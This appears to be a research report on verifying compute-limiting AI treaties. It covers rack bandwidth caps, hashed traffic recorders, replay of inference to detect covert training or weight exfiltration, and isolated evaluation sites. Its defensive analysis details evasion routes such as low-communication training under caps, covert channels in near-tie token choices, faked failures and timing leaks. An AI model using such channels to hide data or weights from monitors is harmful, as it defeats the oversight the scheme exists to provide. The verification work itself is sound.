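The bandwidth gap between training and inference looks wide partly because the nodes were not busy. In the comparison of text with images, requests arrived once every two seconds, so 700 kilobytes a second works out to about 1.4 megabytes per image. A production rack with 100 newer chips could generate images many times faster, and would then exceed 1 megabyte a second unless it compressed the images heavily.

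They set one alarm for traffic that stayed above 1 megabyte a second and another for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly alarm is stricter, since it corresponds to an average of about 560 kilobytes a second. An image service that kept up 700 kilobytes a second for an hour would set it off.

They also tried DiLoCo, a training method that Google researchers designed for slow connections. Each node has a full copy of the model and trains it separately for a set number of steps (500 here). The nodes then calculate how much their weights have changed, average the changes, and start the next round from the result. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Instead of a steady 2 gigabytes a second, there were long periods with no traffic between bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which easily triggered the alarm.

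Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the mechanism withstands basic attempts at subversion, including DiLoCo. Their evidence is stronger for detecting DiLoCo than for stopping it. Sending the original 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second would have taken about 83 minutes. If the DiLoCo run lasted about as long, a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second would have lengthened it to around 28 hours, or 14 if the total counts traffic in both directions. That is a 10- to 20-fold slowdown, well short of the 100-fold slowdown they give as an example of a prohibitive one.

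The DiLoCo test also left out compression. Sending 100 gigabytes evenly over 83 minutes takes about 20 megabytes a second, far above the limit. Hundredfold compression would reduce that to 200 kilobytes a second, below the thresholds for both alarms, and Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for compression of this kind in 2024. The comparison favors the prover more than a frontier run would, because updates for a trillion-parameter model are 125 times as large as those for an 8-billion-parameter one. Still, the experiment does not show how well low-communication training would work under a verifier's cap.

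They acknowledge other weaknesses. The monitoring program is "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the prover's own machines. It covers the main network connection and the links inside each node, but not management networks. Its readings are too infrequent to show short bursts, although a hard cap would not depend on them. The models were small, and the nodes did not use the caching that makes commercial inference efficient.

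None of the workloads was reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that their central assumption holds mainly for pretraining that updates all of a model's weights. They say the mechanism may not be effective for reinforcement learning or low-rank adapters, and leave both for later work. The experiment shows that text inference fits under a bandwidth cap, but it provides no evidence that covert reinforcement learning would exceed the cap.

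Enforcement has progressed beyond the software monitor. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design has prototyped a limiter that caps the traffic of each tray (a unit that slides into a rack). The limiter runs on data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. It therefore does not rely on software running on the server's main processor, but the verifier would still need a way to trust the card and check that no other cable bypasses it.

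### Training that communicates less

DiLoCo reduces traffic in proportion to the number of steps between exchanges, so the savings depend on how many steps the copies can take before they drift too far apart. Scher and Thiergart found that the published results became less favorable as models grew. A model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with ordinary training at 125 steps, and worse still at 500. Scher and Thiergart concluded that 100 steps would probably work. Clymer interprets the DiLoCo papers more favorably, as showing that exchanges could be about 2,000 times less frequent with minimal loss.

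In SparseLoCo, copies of a model exchange updates infrequently and compress them. Each copy sends only the largest changes in its weights, at low precision. In a controlled test with 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, SparseLoCo matched ordinary training while exchanging updates every 50 steps, compressed to one-sixteenth of their full size.

The largest demonstration is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that its developers pretrained with SparseLoCo. About 20 copies of the model exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each update was compressed 146-fold relative to its size at four bytes per parameter. The model is reportedly about as good as Llama 2 70B, from 2023. There was no matching run with ordinary training, so nobody knows how much the method reduced the model's quality. The example site would also use 1,000 copies if each rack trained its own, about 50 times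 as many as in this demonstration.

With Covenant's settings, a cap of 10 megabytes a second would slow training at the example site roughly tenfold. A trillion parameters at four bytes each make an update of 4 terabytes, or about 27 gigabytes after compression, which a rack would take 46 minutes to send. If each training step takes ten seconds, the rack computes for only five minutes (30 steps) between exchanges, so each cycle lasts about 51 minutes instead of five.

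The next table repeats the calculation for other caps. The last column assumes that 500 steps between exchanges would work as well as 30, which is optimistic for the prover.

| Cap on each rack | Slowdown, exchange every 30 steps | Slowdown, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 MB/s | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1 MB/s | 92 | 6 |
| 100 KB/s | 914 | 56 |

These figures count only the time spent sending. Receiving the combined update could double that time, but a rack that kept computing during the transfer would lose less. The slowdown depends heavily on the cap. At 100 kilobytes a second, training with Covenant's settings is almost as slow as the 1,000-fold target requires, but at 10 megabytes a second it is far too fast.

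A more extreme method, training specialist models separately and then merging them, could fit under any of these caps. Clymer cites a paper in which each specialist trained for about 10,000 H100-hours before the merge, which is about four days on a rack of 100 chips. Sending a full terabyte every four days takes 2.9 megabytes a second, or 29 kilobytes a second if the update is compressed 100-fold. Clymer calls this approach plausible with current methods, but notes that models benefit from generalizing across subjects, so specialists that train apart for long periods may lose some of that benefit.

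All of these methods need each rack to hold an entire model during training, which takes several times as much memory as running the model. Lucid assumes eight bytes per parameter for an aggressive recipe and cites about 16 for a conventional one. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need between 8 and about 16 terabytes, while a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. The example site's model is thus close to the largest that one rack could train.

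A larger model would have to be split across racks, which makes a bandwidth cap very effective. In pipeline parallelism, each rack holds some of the model's layers and passes an intermediate result for every token to the next rack. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, each result contains 5,000 two-byte numbers and so takes up 10 kilobytes, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. A link of 125 kilobytes a second could carry only 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression and other improvements raised that rate 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama 3.1.

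Lucid's design exploits this weakness. It keeps racks just large enough to serve current models and sends each incoming request to a random rack, so that one rack cannot easily pass results to another. Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's frontier would take at least 350 times as much computing. Nobody has yet built or attacked the design. The design offers much less protection against training a new model of the current size. At Lucid's cap of 125 megabytes a second, the Covenant-style run would lose less than half its speed.

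### What honest users would give up

The most obvious problem with limiting bandwidth is that loading a model becomes very slow. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading Llama 3.1 at 125 kilobytes a second would take about 75 days. They suggest a physical switch that restores the full connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin offer other options, such as allowing rare bursts above the limit, or having a server that the verifier trusts check the weights before passing them on.

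The choice matters more for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The example site's model would load in about 20 seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits a second. If the verifier opened such a connection every 48 hours without checking what went through it, a prover could install 15 complete new checkpoints a month without compressing them. Only the server that checks the weights would prevent this.

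Removing the backend network also makes inference less flexible. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache so that it does not have to read the text again. Many services move these caches between racks, for example when some chips specialize in reading prompts and others in writing replies. At 30 kilobytes per token, the cache for a 25,000-token conversation is 750 megabytes and would take over 12 minutes to move at 1 megabyte a second. Developers could avoid these transfers by keeping each conversation on one rack. Alternatively, the verifier could leave small groups of racks connected, but each group could then train a larger model because the cap would not apply within the group.

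Lucid's design requires more changes. Its racks would accept only requests and return only replies, so an agent's web searches and programs would have to run elsewhere, with each result coming back as a new request. Because the router sends every request to a random rack, that rack would have to receive and process the whole conversation each time. Lucid calls the restriction to pure inference its most burdensome requirement for developers, but expects text services to adapt fairly easily.

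Images and video are harder to accommodate. Lucid estimates that image inputs need 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model reads, compared with about four for text, and that a rack handling many images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen would send images all day. A model that controls a robot from video might need even more bandwidth.

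Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting some racks to text and supervising the others more closely, or compressing the data on either side of the limiter. They also suggest capping only a model's output, so that it could take in images and video but reply only in text. An output cap might work against pretraining, because each rack has to send its updates out. It would not stop covert reinforcement learning, because the racks receive the new weights as incoming data, which would not be capped. At 30 megabytes a second, a 3-gigabyte update would arrive in under two minutes.

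### Why reinforcement learning can fit under the cap

The caps slow pretraining because every rack has to exchange large updates with the others, and in the simplest arrangement its chips sit idle until the exchange finishes. But when a prover splits reinforcement learning between hidden and monitored chips, the hidden chips exchange the gradients among themselves over cables that inspectors have not unplugged, so the caps do not slow this exchange.

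The monitored racks can keep generating rollouts during an upload, so the bandwidth cap makes the rollouts staler but doesn't reduce their number. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would slow a Covenant-style pretraining run at the example site about 92-fold, but racks under the same limit could still generate rollouts at full speed.

Random routing would make covert reinforcement learning only slightly harder. It obstructs pipeline training because each intermediate result is useful to only one or a few racks. In reinforcement learning, every rack that generates rollouts needs the same new weights, so data that reaches a random rack is still useful there.

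Of the three limits, 100 kilobytes a second would delay the prover's updates the most. The verifier could not set it much lower, because Scher and Thiergart estimate that incoming prompts need 85 kilobytes a second. Even a limit that leaves reinforcement learning workable sets a minimum time for new weights to arrive. If the verifier wipes the rack's memory at shorter intervals than that, the upload never finishes.

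A cap on outgoing data is even less useful, because a covert rack's selected rollouts would fit easily within the 17 kilobytes per second that Scher and Thiergart estimate for customers' replies.

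## Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

Since a bandwidth cap lets rollouts through, the verifier also has to test whether the declared model generated the outgoing text. Inference is a fixed calculation, so anyone with the same weights, request and random numbers should be able to repeat it and get the same reply. If the replies differ, something other than the declared model produced the recorded one, possibly a covert checkpoint.

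### The procedure

1. Tap every cable that crosses the boundary. The boundary can enclose one rack or a whole data center, but inspectors have to make sure that nothing else leads out, because a single untapped cable defeats the later steps.

2. Commit to the record. As traffic passes, a device computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) and sends it to the verifier, who notes the time. Changing one character of the record would change the hash, and there is no practical way to construct a second record with the same hash. The prover keeps the data and the verifier keeps the hashes, so the prover cannot rewrite the record later.

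3. Choose a random sample afterwards. If the prover could predict the choice, it would cheat only in the records that nobody was going to check.

4. Recompute the sample. The prover supplies the requests, replies and settings, and a replay server runs the declared model on them. Both sides also have to agree on who may see the weights and the customers' prompts.

5. Compare. The supplied data has to match the earlier hash, and the recomputed reply has to match the recorded one.

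A match shows that the declared model would have written the reply, but not why anyone wanted it, so rollouts that the declared model itself generates will pass.

Replay also does little to limit incoming data. A request can contain anything, and the replay server can confirm the declared model's reply to it. New weights disguised as requests would therefore pass this check, so the verifier still needs the bandwidth cap to slow their transfer.

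### A recorder that neither side has to trust

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a recorder that covers a whole data center. The recorder taps the links between the site and the outside world, and the paper leaves the cables between racks for later work. Traffic usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway inside the building decrypts it. The recorder sits just behind this gateway, where it can read incoming requests and outgoing replies.

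The device hashes the content of each packet, meaning the text and its formatting, but not the headers, which networks use to deliver packets. Headers contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and a prover could use these to pass a message, so the device overwrites them with random values. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

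Because neither side would trust the other's processor to do this honestly, the design lets each watch the other's equipment:

- Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fiber, so both sides receive the same signal. The prover gets a copy of everything that goes to the verifier and can check that it contains only the expected hashes.
- The random values come from a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. Neither side can steer the result.
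- The prover controls a last stage that evens out the timing of the hashes, so that the verifier's processor cannot use timing to leak customers' data. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this stage has not altered the hashes.

To answer a challenge, the prover has to know which requests produced the replies covered by each hash. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one hash covers 150 packets with one token in each. The first 120 contain a complete reply, and the other 30 contain the start of a second. When the verifier picks this hash, the prover looks up both requests, and the replay server reproduces the replies and rebuilds the same 150 packets. Covering more packets with each hash reduces the number of hashes to store but increases the work per challenge. With one hash a month, a single challenge would require recomputing a month of traffic.

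Storage looks affordable. For a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store about 1.3 million terabytes a year. The disks would cost around 22.5 million euros, which they put at less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper and that the data is not compressed.

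The device's parts are familiar, but no one has yet put them together or had specialists try to defeat the result. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. Their 100,000-chip site would send out 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Dedicated hardware should close most of this gap. Earlier researchers built devices that rewrite headers at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges already use commercial taps to time-stamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

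A prover could still leak small amounts of data, for example by faking hardware failures and encoding a message in the point where each reply breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could send only about 1 kilobit a day this way without exceeding a normal failure rate. They expect the replies themselves to leak far more.

### How many records to check

Suppose the verifier checks a random fraction p of all records, and the prover has slipped in k false ones. Each false record escapes with probability 1 − p. All of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

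1 − (1 − p)^k

A replay server with 1 percent of the site's compute would be ten racks at the example site. If it is 10 times less efficient than the racks it checks, it can repeat 0.1 percent of their work, so p is 0.001. On average, about 1,000 false records will pass before the verifier catches one.

| False records | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
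| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

A covert training run would soon send out a thousand records. If the prover kept one rollout in 16, a monitored rack generating rollouts full time would need to send out about 1,060 rollouts a day. If each left the site as a false record, the verifier would catch about one a day from that rack alone. A run that lasted weeks would almost certainly be caught, if one false record were enough to prove a violation.

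The same formula gives the number of checks a verifier needs. If a fraction f of the records is false, n random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* uses this version to show that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching a prover who falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks does not depend on the total amount of traffic, so checking a large site appears to take little computation.

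Covert reinforcement learning could falsify a much smaller fraction of records. At 6,200 tokens a second per rack and 6,000 tokens per request (the average in a usage study that *Bit-Exact* cites), the example site would handle about 89 million requests a day. The 1,060 false records from one covert rack would be about one in 84,000. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier would catch one about every 26 days. A verifier who wants to detect a single covert rack quickly should therefore check a fixed fraction of traffic rather than a fixed number of requests.

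### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Contrary to the assumption so far, an honest record often doesn't match when the verifier recomputes it, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

A calculator that keeps three significant digits can get different totals from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time. They split each sum into parts and work on these in parallel, so there are many possible orders.

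The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. Inference software processes several requests together in a batch, and it may split the sums differently when the batch size changes. A customer who sends the same request at a quiet time and at a busy time may therefore get two different replies from the same model. Other software versions and other generations of chips can also change the order.

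A tiny rounding difference can change a word when a verifier recomputes a reply. For each position in the reply, the model gives every possible token a score. In a common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. But if the two best totals are 7.412 and 7.411, a rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse their order. Later tokens depend on the one chosen, so the original and recomputed replies may have little in common from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though the software added no random numbers and always picked the token with the highest score.

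The replay server can read the request and the recorded reply together and work out which token it would have chosen at each position, instead of writing a new reply. One changed token then doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. This also takes less compute, because models read text faster than they write it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical efficiency gain at 3 to 10 times. If a replay server with 1 percent of the site's compute were three times as efficient as the racks, it could check 3 percent of the traffic, and the verifier could expect to catch about one in every 33 false records.

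The near-ties remain, and at each one an honest server might have chosen either token, so the verifier has to accept both. A dishonest prover can use this as a covert channel by choosing one token to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The reply still reads normally, and each choice looks like a rounding difference. If the verifier accepts N different tokens at a position, the prover can send up to log₂ N bits there.

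### How much a tolerance can leak

Rinberg and colleagues measured this channel for a different purpose: to stop an intruder controlling a company's inference server from smuggling out the model's weights in replies to customers. In their design, the company logs every request, reply and seed, and a separate server replays a random sample. They assume that nobody can tamper with the log or predict the sample, that the replay server can be trusted, and that data cannot leave by another route. A company can arrange most of these conditions for itself, but under a treaty, network taps and inspections would have to ensure them.

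For each token, their method estimates the probability that an honest server would have chosen it, given the seed and normal rounding differences. Likely tokens count as safe. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices before the random numbers are applied, and as dangerous otherwise. They then calculated the most information an intruder could send by choosing freely among the tokens the verifier would accept at each position.

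The tests covered four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chat logs and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel's full capacity, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long, for example more than 200 days instead of one. Replaying a sample on a separate machine does not slow the service down, so the main cost is the replay server.

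A leak of 0.5 percent is still large for a big site. A token from this model's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so Cankaya and colleagues convert the leak to about 0.1 bits per token. They calculate that 200,000 chips running at full speed would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues estimate 200 days because they assume much less traffic.

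Rinberg and colleagues also derive a tighter limit. In their experiments, only about 2 percent of positions had more than one plausible token. With two choices at each of these, the leak would be about 0.02 bits per token. This limit applies only if the receiver does not know the seed and the server has little time to search for suitable replies. A state that ran both the data center and the hidden site could share the seed between them, so a treaty verifier should not rely on the tighter figure.

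False alarms are also a problem. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, while its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent, which Cankaya and colleagues use. Even 0.01 percent is high if it applies to each token, because one in 20 honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm, and a 25,000-token agent transcript would contain 2.5 on average.

A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), supports this. It tested four models and found that 0.4 to 1.75 percent of honest tokens failed to match on replay, and that between 41 and 87 percent of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the study tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule produced a false alarm in at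 least 98 percent of honest series of 250 replies.

Their alternative adds up evidence across replies. A running score starts at 1, rises after each reply with an unusual mismatch, and falls slightly after each reply without one. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. They set the rules so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. A treaty verifier needs such a guarantee because frequent false alarms weaken deterrence. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

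The new method raised no false alarms in the tests, though the researchers built their 1,000 honest series for each model by resampling a small set of replies. It caught every sender who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. When senders knew the seed, it caught all of them on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.03 bits per token within 250 replies. A treaty verifier could check far more than 250 replies, but this would help only if the leak caused more unusual mismatches than the calibration allows for.

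To see what such leaks mean for reinforcement learning, suppose that every rack at the example site handles 6,200 tokens a second and that all the site's replies leak at the same rate. A rollout is 100 kilobytes, as before.

| Leak per token | Leak from the whole site | Time to send 1 TB of weights | Rollouts sent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 78 KB/s | 150 days | 67,000 |
| 0.03 bits | 23 KB/s | 500 days | 20,000 |
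| 0.02 bits | 16 KB/s | 750 days | 13,000 |

A tolerance that makes stealing the weights impractical can thus still let many rollouts out. If each update used 1,000 rollouts, even the smallest leak in the table would carry enough for 13 updates a day, and compressing the text would allow more. These are worst cases, because the prover would have to control nearly every reply and leak as much as possible in each. It would also need spare capacity to generate the rollouts. If it kept one rollout in 16 and sent 67,000 a day, about 63 of the 1,000 racks would have to generate rollouts full time.

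### Telling one model from another

The leak matters when the declared model writes the replies and the prover hides something in them. A prover might instead pass off text from a covert checkpoint as the declared model's. *DiFR*, by Karvonen and colleagues, is more informative about the second case because it tests how well replay detects that a provider has changed the model or its settings.

They used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens with each of nine setups. Some setups were honest variations, such as a different type of chip. Others contained a deliberate change, such as storing the weights at four bits each instead of 16, compressing the cache, using the wrong seed, or raising the temperature (a setting that makes the model's choices more random) from 1.0 to 1.1. The replay server scored each token by how far its total fell below the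 winning token's, then averaged the scores over many tokens.

More than 98 percent of honest tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives. The method could detect four-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but it needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect cache compression. The smallest changes were harder to detect when the verifier had to allow for several types of chip. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic method could not reliably detect the change in temperature unless the replay server used the same type of chip and the same software as the provider.

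Karvonen and colleagues did not test a checkpoint from reinforcement learning. One update may change a model less than compressing its weights to four bits does, so an early checkpoint could be hard to tell from the declared model. But a 25,000-token rollout contains at least five times as many tokens as the verifier needed to detect cache compression, and the checkpoints move further from the declared model as training continues. Testing real checkpoints would be easy and more informative for a verifier than these comparisons.

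The provider only has to record the seeds, since the replies themselves contain the evidence. *DiFR* does not give the remaining leak in bits. If 2 percent of tokens had three acceptable choices each, the leak would be about 0.03 bits per token, and a prover who picked prompts with many near-ties could send more.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a check in which the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. This check detected four-bit weights from just two tokens. But someone could write any text, run the declared model over it afterwards, and save a valid fingerprint. The check on the seed and tokens is therefore still needed to show that the declared model could have written the text, since the fingerprint shows only that the model processed it.

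Replay also detects honest mistakes. According to *DiFR*, Anthropic took weeks to find a bug in its inference service that made the model write Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts. AI companies therefore have their own reasons to develop replay tools. But if a treaty verifier had been replaying that traffic, the bug could have looked like a violation.

### Removing the tolerance

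*Bit-Exact* takes a different approach. Its author, Cankaya, who also led the work on the traffic recorder, argues that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. The chips do the same additions in the same order whenever the conditions are the same, so a verifier who knows the conditions should get identical results, down to the last bit. The prover would have to record:

- the type of chip
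- the exact weights, in the format the chips used
- how it split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but it is only one number per step. The verifier also needs the seed and the other settings that determine how the software chooses tokens.

Cankaya ran the same inputs repeatedly through several families of open models, using standard inference software. Under the same conditions, the results were identical, including on different chips of the same type, except for some models whose weights were stored as small whole numbers. He traced the differences to a software routine that adds parallel parts of a sum in whatever order they finish. Another routine for the same weights gave identical results every time, so a treaty could forbid the first one.

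He also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so a verifier could repeat the calculation without owning or trusting the other side's chips. When four types of Nvidia chip used an open library of routines, the program reproduced their results for the main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model bit for bit. For the model's attention part, he compared about 71 million intermediate values. The results also matched with Nvidia's own library, which most software uses, except for very short inputs on the H100. The program reproduced a complete pass through the model on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

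Exact replay would remove the leak described above, because only one token would be correct at each position and the verifier would detect any other choice as soon as it checked that record. It would also expose a covert checkpoint much sooner than the statistical methods could. If the prover saves a hash of one intermediate result from deep in the model, even a small change to the weights will almost certainly change the hash. The prover could still send a little information through faked failures or packet timing. It might also send some through the seed if it could choose the seed after seeing the reply, so seeds should come from a coin-flip protocol as well.

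Exact replay is less reliable at detecting changes in batch size, so a perfect match does not prove that the declared requests were the only ones on the chip. A prover could try to add unreported requests, such as rollouts, to a batch of declared ones. The larger batch often changes the rounding in the declared replies, and replay would then reveal the extra requests, but Cankaya found that some batch sizes give identical results. When the model was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference. When it was writing, identical results became rarer as the text grew longer. The content of the other requests never affected the results.

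Recording adds almost no work for the prover, since the service runs at its normal speed and only has to log a few more numbers. The verifier has more work to do. Reading a recorded reply in one pass rounds differently from writing it token by token, so exact replay has to follow the original steps and loses the 3- to 10-fold saving. *Bit-Exact* estimates that 3,200 checks a day would need about three ordinary processors. Imitating the chips' rounding would raise that number at least tenfold. With ten times as many checks and much longer texts, the total would reach several thousand processors. These figures are calculated from the number of operations, and nobody has run the program at this scale.

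### What deterministic software costs

Developers can also make inference easier to repeat by using routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The prover then wouldn't need to record the batch size.

Estimates of the overhead differ. *Bit-Exact* reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab achieved this with a loss of about 20 percent of throughput. A loss of that size at the example site would be equivalent to losing 200 racks, and the developer would need 250 more to serve the same customers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the routines behind its V4 models, and negligible overhead for the part that makes writing independent of batch size. DeepSeek was describing its own software, and *Bit-Exact* repeats the claim without testing it. The difference matters a great deal for a treaty, and an independent tester could settle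 it by timing the same model on the same chips with and without these routines.

Even if these routines added no overhead, they would stop batch size from affecting the rounding, so the verifier could not detect unreported requests in a batch from the replies. Cankaya suggests that a treaty might require routines whose results do depend on batch size, so that the verifier can check it. If the verifier can account for a rack's capacity in some other way, it loses little by accepting batch-invariant routines.

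### Keeping up with changing software

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that exact matching will be enough in practice and expect statistical checks to remain necessary. For an exact match, a verifier has to reproduce a real service's setup, which includes several types of chip, custom routines and software that changes often. In Cankaya's measurements, moving between two neighboring versions of Nvidia's programming tools changed nothing on an A100, but moving between two versions further apart shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

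The objection is strongest in the setting Karvonen and colleagues had in mind, where customers compare companies that share no software. Under a treaty, the declared model includes its inference code, so the verifier can insist on a fixed list of approved versions. The prover would have to archive each version for as long as the verifier could challenge records made with it. Updates would take longer because both sides would need to test each one before deployment. This would be a real burden for companies used to improving their software continually, but it requires no new science.

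Imitating the chips in software is more fragile than replaying on identical chips. Each new generation of chips needs a new profile. Cankaya also could not predict which routine Nvidia's library would use, so he had to catalog the choices one by one, and some of the routines are secret. His program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and make up most frontier systems. He expects it to extend to them because they use the same basic operations. His repeated runs on real chips gave identical results for most of the mixture-of-experts models he tried.

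Replaying on identical chips avoids these problems but requires hardware that one side may not trust. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting network taps around the replay server too, so that neither side has to trust its chips. This looks like the more realistic option for a treaty in the next few years. The verifier could demand exact matches wherever the software allows them and use statistical checks for the rest, as long as it includes what could leak from the statistically checked racks in its estimate of how much data the prover could be sending out.

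## Checking without revealing the model or its users' data

Recomputing a reply requires the model's weights, its inference code and a customer's prompt, and a rival state must not see any of them. A rival that stole the weights could run the model, and the code would show how the developer built it. Prompts can contain anything from medical questions to government plans. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes that the verifier may be a government working with all its domestic companies to steal such material, and that the prover may be a similar alliance trying to cheat. Lucid Computing thinks the most important advantage of a bandwidth cap over recomputation is that it avoids this problem.

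The ways of handling it differ mainly in whose machine repeats the work.

| Approach | What the verifier learns | What could leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated evaluation site | Whether sampled records pass any test both sides accept | Small secrets, through faults or hidden signals | Replay machines, shielding, guards |
| Replay on the prover's machine | Whether each task stays within agreed limits | Very little beyond sizes and timing | Replay machines, and weaker assurance |
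| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a committed model produced a reply | The model's architecture, perhaps timing | Much more computation per checked reply |
| Trusted hardware | Which code the chip reports running | Everything, if someone breaks the chip | Little computation, but both sides must trust the chip |

### An isolated evaluation site

*A system overview*, a working draft by Cankaya, keeps all confidential data on the prover's premises, even in encrypted form. The verifier brings its own computer to a sealed room inside the data center, and the prover puts one of its own beside it. A check would then go as follows:

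1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a link that works in only one direction. The sending end has a laser and no detector, and the receiving end has a detector and no laser. The prover watches the fiber for light going the wrong way.

2. The prover supplies the matching data, the settings needed to repeat the computation, and a manifest, which is its own account of the requests and replies in the data.

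3. Each side's computer checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, then has the inference repeated. A computer simple enough to secure is too slow to run a large model, so it directs faster machines that its owner trusts less.

4. Both computers screen the result. They check that the work was inference, that the model was on the approved list, and that the reply did not serve a banned purpose.

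5. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

6. The verdict goes out through a relay that the prover controls and the verifier can check, like the last stage of the traffic recorder.

If the check finds nothing suspicious, the verifier learns only which hashes passed. Otherwise, the message identifies the hashes of the suspicious records, and the two sides investigate under rules they agreed on beforehand.

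Because the verifier owns one of the computers, it knows which program that computer ran. It can check the weights and code against the approved list. Without such a list, it would have to decide whether an arbitrary program was training a model, and by Rice's theorem no test can do this correctly for every program. The verifier can also recheck stored records years later with better screening software, so a cheating prover has to evade future tools as well as current ones.

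The two computers could agree on a verdict that leaks a secret. If the verifier's screening program reported a problem whenever a chosen bit of the weights was 1, both computers would run it correctly and reach the same verdict, which would reveal that bit. The prover therefore has to read and approve each screening program, and the design has both sides sign the code before anyone runs it.

Deliberate faults are harder to rule out. If the verifier has rigged its computer to disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the verifier learns one bit from its absence. *A system overview* proposes an agreed limit on such faults. At one fault a day, a 10-kilobyte description of an algorithm would take 219 years to leak. If the verifier could choose which of 1,000 daily checks to spoil, each fault would leak about ten bits, and the same description would take 22 years.

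A modified machine might also leak data through the walls as radio signals, heat, sound or power fluctuations. Cankaya estimates separately that physical isolation could limit such leaks to kilobits a second for less than 1 percent of a data center's cost. That estimate excludes the replay machines. *A system overview* sets a target for the whole system of under 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1 percent.

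| Secret | Size | Time at 1 kilobit/s | Time at 10 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the example site's model | 1 TB | 254 years | 25 years |
| The same weights, compressed 100-fold | 10 GB | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| One long agent transcript | 100 KB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Short description of an algorithm | 10 KB | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |

The weights are safe for centuries only at the lowest rate and without compression. Compressing them 100-fold without ruining the model may be possible, so a developer planning for a long agreement should allow for it. Even the lowest rate is too high to protect a short secret or an individual customer's conversation.

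An inference-only agreement helps a little, because only what inference uses has to enter the room. The developer can keep its training methods, which may be its most valuable secrets, out of it. The model's architecture and the sampled prompts still have to enter. The sampled traffic can also include administrators' logins and other customers' files, because the network taps record everything that passes through them.

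Nobody has built the site. *A system overview* calls its own treatment of threats underdeveloped and asks security specialists to look for weaknesses. It also notes that an attacker could practice on a replica in secret and wait to attack until the method worked reliably. The attack would still have to defeat several layers of security at once, and a verifier caught stealing would face political consequences, as would a prover caught training.

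### Replay on the prover's own machine

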